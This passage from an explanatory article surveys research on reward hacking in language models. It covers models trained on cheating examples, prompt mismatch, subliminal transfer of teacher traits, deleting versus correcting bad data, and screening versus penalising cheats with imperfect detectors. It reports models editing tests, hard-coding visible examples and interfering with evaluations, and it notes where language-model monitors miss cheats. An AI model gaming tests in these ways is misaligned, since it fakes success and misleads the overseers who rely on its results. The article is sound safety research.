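In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Models trained on a higher share of cheating examples generally began cheating sooner during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three levels.

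The same model had stayed under 20% after training on the full dataset, which had about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, compared with 100 among 2,000 in the 5% version. The share of cheats therefore seems to matter more than the number, though the smaller set also gave the model less practice at solving the problems honestly.

Honest examples may offer some protection against learning to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated about 60% of the time after GRPO alone, but only about 19% of the time when GRPO followed SFT on data with 5% cheats. The two experiments may not be fully comparable, but the result fits the idea that a model with a good honest method is less likely to move towards a dishonest one.

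The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues had another model judge which solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, were cheats. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of cheats among these solutions rose from 3% before any training to 38% after SFT and GRPO. On harder problems, it reached 14%. The model cheated differently here, mostly by writing code that fitted the visible examples. This suggests it had learned something broader than one trick, although the judge's agreement with human labels was good but not perfect.

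Countdown-Code is a small, artificial setting in which the model can edit the test and finishes in one reply. A benchmark whose tests the model can't access would prevent this form of cheating, but not all others.

### When every example is honest

Removing all the cheats worked in Countdown-Code but failed in an August 2025 experiment in which the researchers had encouraged the model to cheat during data collection.

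Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one, and the model wrote such code in 28% of its attempts. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, using a language model as a judge and then checking the data by hand. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those solutions.

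The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, and nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way only on cheats. When the encouraging prompt was left in the training examples, the same honest solutions made the model cheat less, so the increase depended on removing the prompt.

Readers objected that the final code was honest but the reasoning before it might not have been, in which case the model was learning to think about cheating. One reader asked to see a random sample. The researchers looked at ten examples and judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. In the full set, half of the examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong.

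The reply partly concedes the point. Most of the examples look harmless, but a third is enough to teach a habit of aiming for the tests. The researchers had concluded that this reasoning was part of the cause, because the data also made other OpenAI models cheat more than ordinary training did. They agreed that training on the code without the reasoning would be a valuable test, but they hadn't run it.

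Another reader suspected that the judge had missed some cheats. The researchers had found two or three by hand and removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which didn't need a judge to tell cheats from honest answers.

The researchers don't think this explains why leading models cheat today. But collecting data under one prompt and training under another is common. STaR removes its hints before training, and FailForge removes its written advice. Neither encourages cheating, but a pipeline that prompts its teacher to make the tests pass by any means, and then deletes that instruction before training, would create much the same mismatch.

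Inoculation prompting uses the mismatch in the opposite direction. Researchers invite the model to cheat during training and withdraw the invitation afterwards, so that it learns to cheat only when asked. When Khalifa and colleagues tried this, two models cheated almost every time during training but almost never after the invitation was withdrawn. The models' honest success rate fell, though, and only partly recovered.

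### Traits that no single example shows

Even data without suspicious reasoning can pass on a teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything but three-digit numbers and separators. A student trained on the remaining lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

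The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student of the cat-loving teacher chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

One explanation is that a teacher and student with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. Whatever made the teacher like cats also slightly changed which numbers it wrote. When the student learns to match those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it also comes to like cats.

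Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in up to 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in at most 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

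*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) disagrees about LoRA, reporting transfer when all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model, were trained. It also reports much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students chose the animal more readily than any control did, and the typical gain in probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% of the students beat every control, and the typical gain was under one point.

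They also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In such cases, a filter that inspects examples one at a time cannot detect the signal, because the signal is in how often each number appears across the whole dataset.

None of these three studies tests whether a teacher that cheats can pass on the habit through honest solutions, and a favourite animal is a very different trait from cheating. The concern is that a model might learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, and researchers might then train a fresh copy of the original model on its honest successes. Teacher and student would then share the same starting weights, the condition under which transfer is strongest.

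### Deleting examples or correcting them

Deletion can also fail because the remaining examples teach the same behavior. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines a Gemini model that sometimes doubted the year was really 2026, a trait it picked up during SFT on answers from another Gemini model. Of 10,000 prompts, 734 had answers that mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts from the training data had almost no effect, but replacing their answers with ones from a different family of models removed the trait.

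The researchers count this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student had different starting weights. That argument is weaker now that Tang, Anand and Paulo have found some transfer between models with different starting weights. A simpler possibility is that the other Gemini answers contained milder versions of the same behaviour. The results are preliminary.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting examples of reward hacking with correcting them. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 examples of cheating and 605 harmless ones. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's behaviour on 150 new tasks, from 0 for no cheating to 100. In other versions of the experiment, Epifano either deleted a quarter of the cheating examples (151) or replaced them with honest answers to the same prompts. The table also shows a similar experiment with bad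 medical advice, because training on it can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

| Measure | All bad examples kept | A quarter deleted | A quarter corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating score | 63.5 | 63.3 | 42.3 |
| Harmful answers after bad medical advice (%) | 28.5 | 26.8 | 19.5 |

The 21-point gap in the cheating score between deletion and correction is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.020), although it comes from only three training runs of each version. Epifano calls the result unresolved because it fell short of a threshold set in advance, a drop of at least 21.3 points, or half of what the cheating examples had added. That seems too strict, because the gap was in the same direction in all three runs, though its exact size is uncertain (95% confidence interval 8 to 34 points).

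The comparison doesn't show that deleting cheats is useless, because three quarters of them stayed in the data. After the deletion, every remaining example of a task that could be gamed still showed the model gaming it. Correction added the first honest answers to such tasks. Khalifa and colleagues got a different result when they deleted all the cheats from a dataset that was already about 99% honest.

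Honest answers to other prompts of the same kind worked about as well, lowering the score by 22 points compared with deletion. Training on honest behaviour in such tasks seems to matter more than which particular cheats it replaces. So a team that can't find all the cheats in its data may still benefit from adding good examples.

Lucky or dishonest successes can be hard to find. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) describes attempts to remove the examples that seemed most responsible for various behaviours of a fine-tuned model. This was generally no more effective than removing examples at random, though the methods seemed to work better in narrower fine-tuning.

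### Screening against penalties

When researchers detect a cheat during reinforcement learning, they can screen out the attempt, dropping it from the update much as a filter drops an example from SFT. They can instead keep the attempt and penalize it, lowering its reward so that the model is less likely to repeat it.

In a 2025 benchmark, Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems in a setting where the evaluation had a loophole. Without any safeguard, the trained model cheated 79% of the time on new problems, up from almost never. With a perfect detector, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either safeguard also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

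Cheating rose even though screening removed every cheat, apparently because the model sometimes solved a problem correctly and also tried to interfere with the evaluation. These attempts didn't count as cheats because the solutions were correct, so they passed screening and training reinforced the interference. Filtering SFT data by outcome has the same weakness, even when the filter uses the true outcome.

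Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening when detectors were imperfect. Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. When a language model served as the detector, it caught 85–95% of the cheats, but its labels were right only about half the time during training. Penalties still prevented cheating, while screening failed to do so in two of three runs. But penalties also punished honest solutions that the detector had flagged by mistake. At the same accuracy, the penalised models solved about two percentage points fewer problems.

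A penalty can also be too small for the detector's error rate. In the one penalty run that failed, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 and a correct one earned 3.5. The detector caught 90% of the cheats, which then earned 0.5, and missed the rest, which earned the full 3.5. The average reward for a cheat was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Cheating therefore still received a higher reward than an honest failure, which was the only alternative on problems the model couldn't solve. A larger penalty would have fixed this. With a reward of 0 for each detected cheat, the average reward would have been 0.35.

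Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties on the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student that had already learned from the teacher's cheats. All the penalties brought cheating below 20% while the honest success rate kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. The largest also cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to cheat reduced cheating faster, but the honest success rate fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled at about 40% with the milder wording.

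Ordinary SFT can't penalize cheating, so it depends on finding the cheats beforehand. Khalifa and colleagues recommend checking the data once, before SFT, where researchers can verify that a success is real, and using penalties during reinforcement learning where they can't. Most software tasks have no exact check, so researchers usually have a language model read the transcripts instead. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses this kind of monitor to count cheating in its own tests and treats the totals as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.
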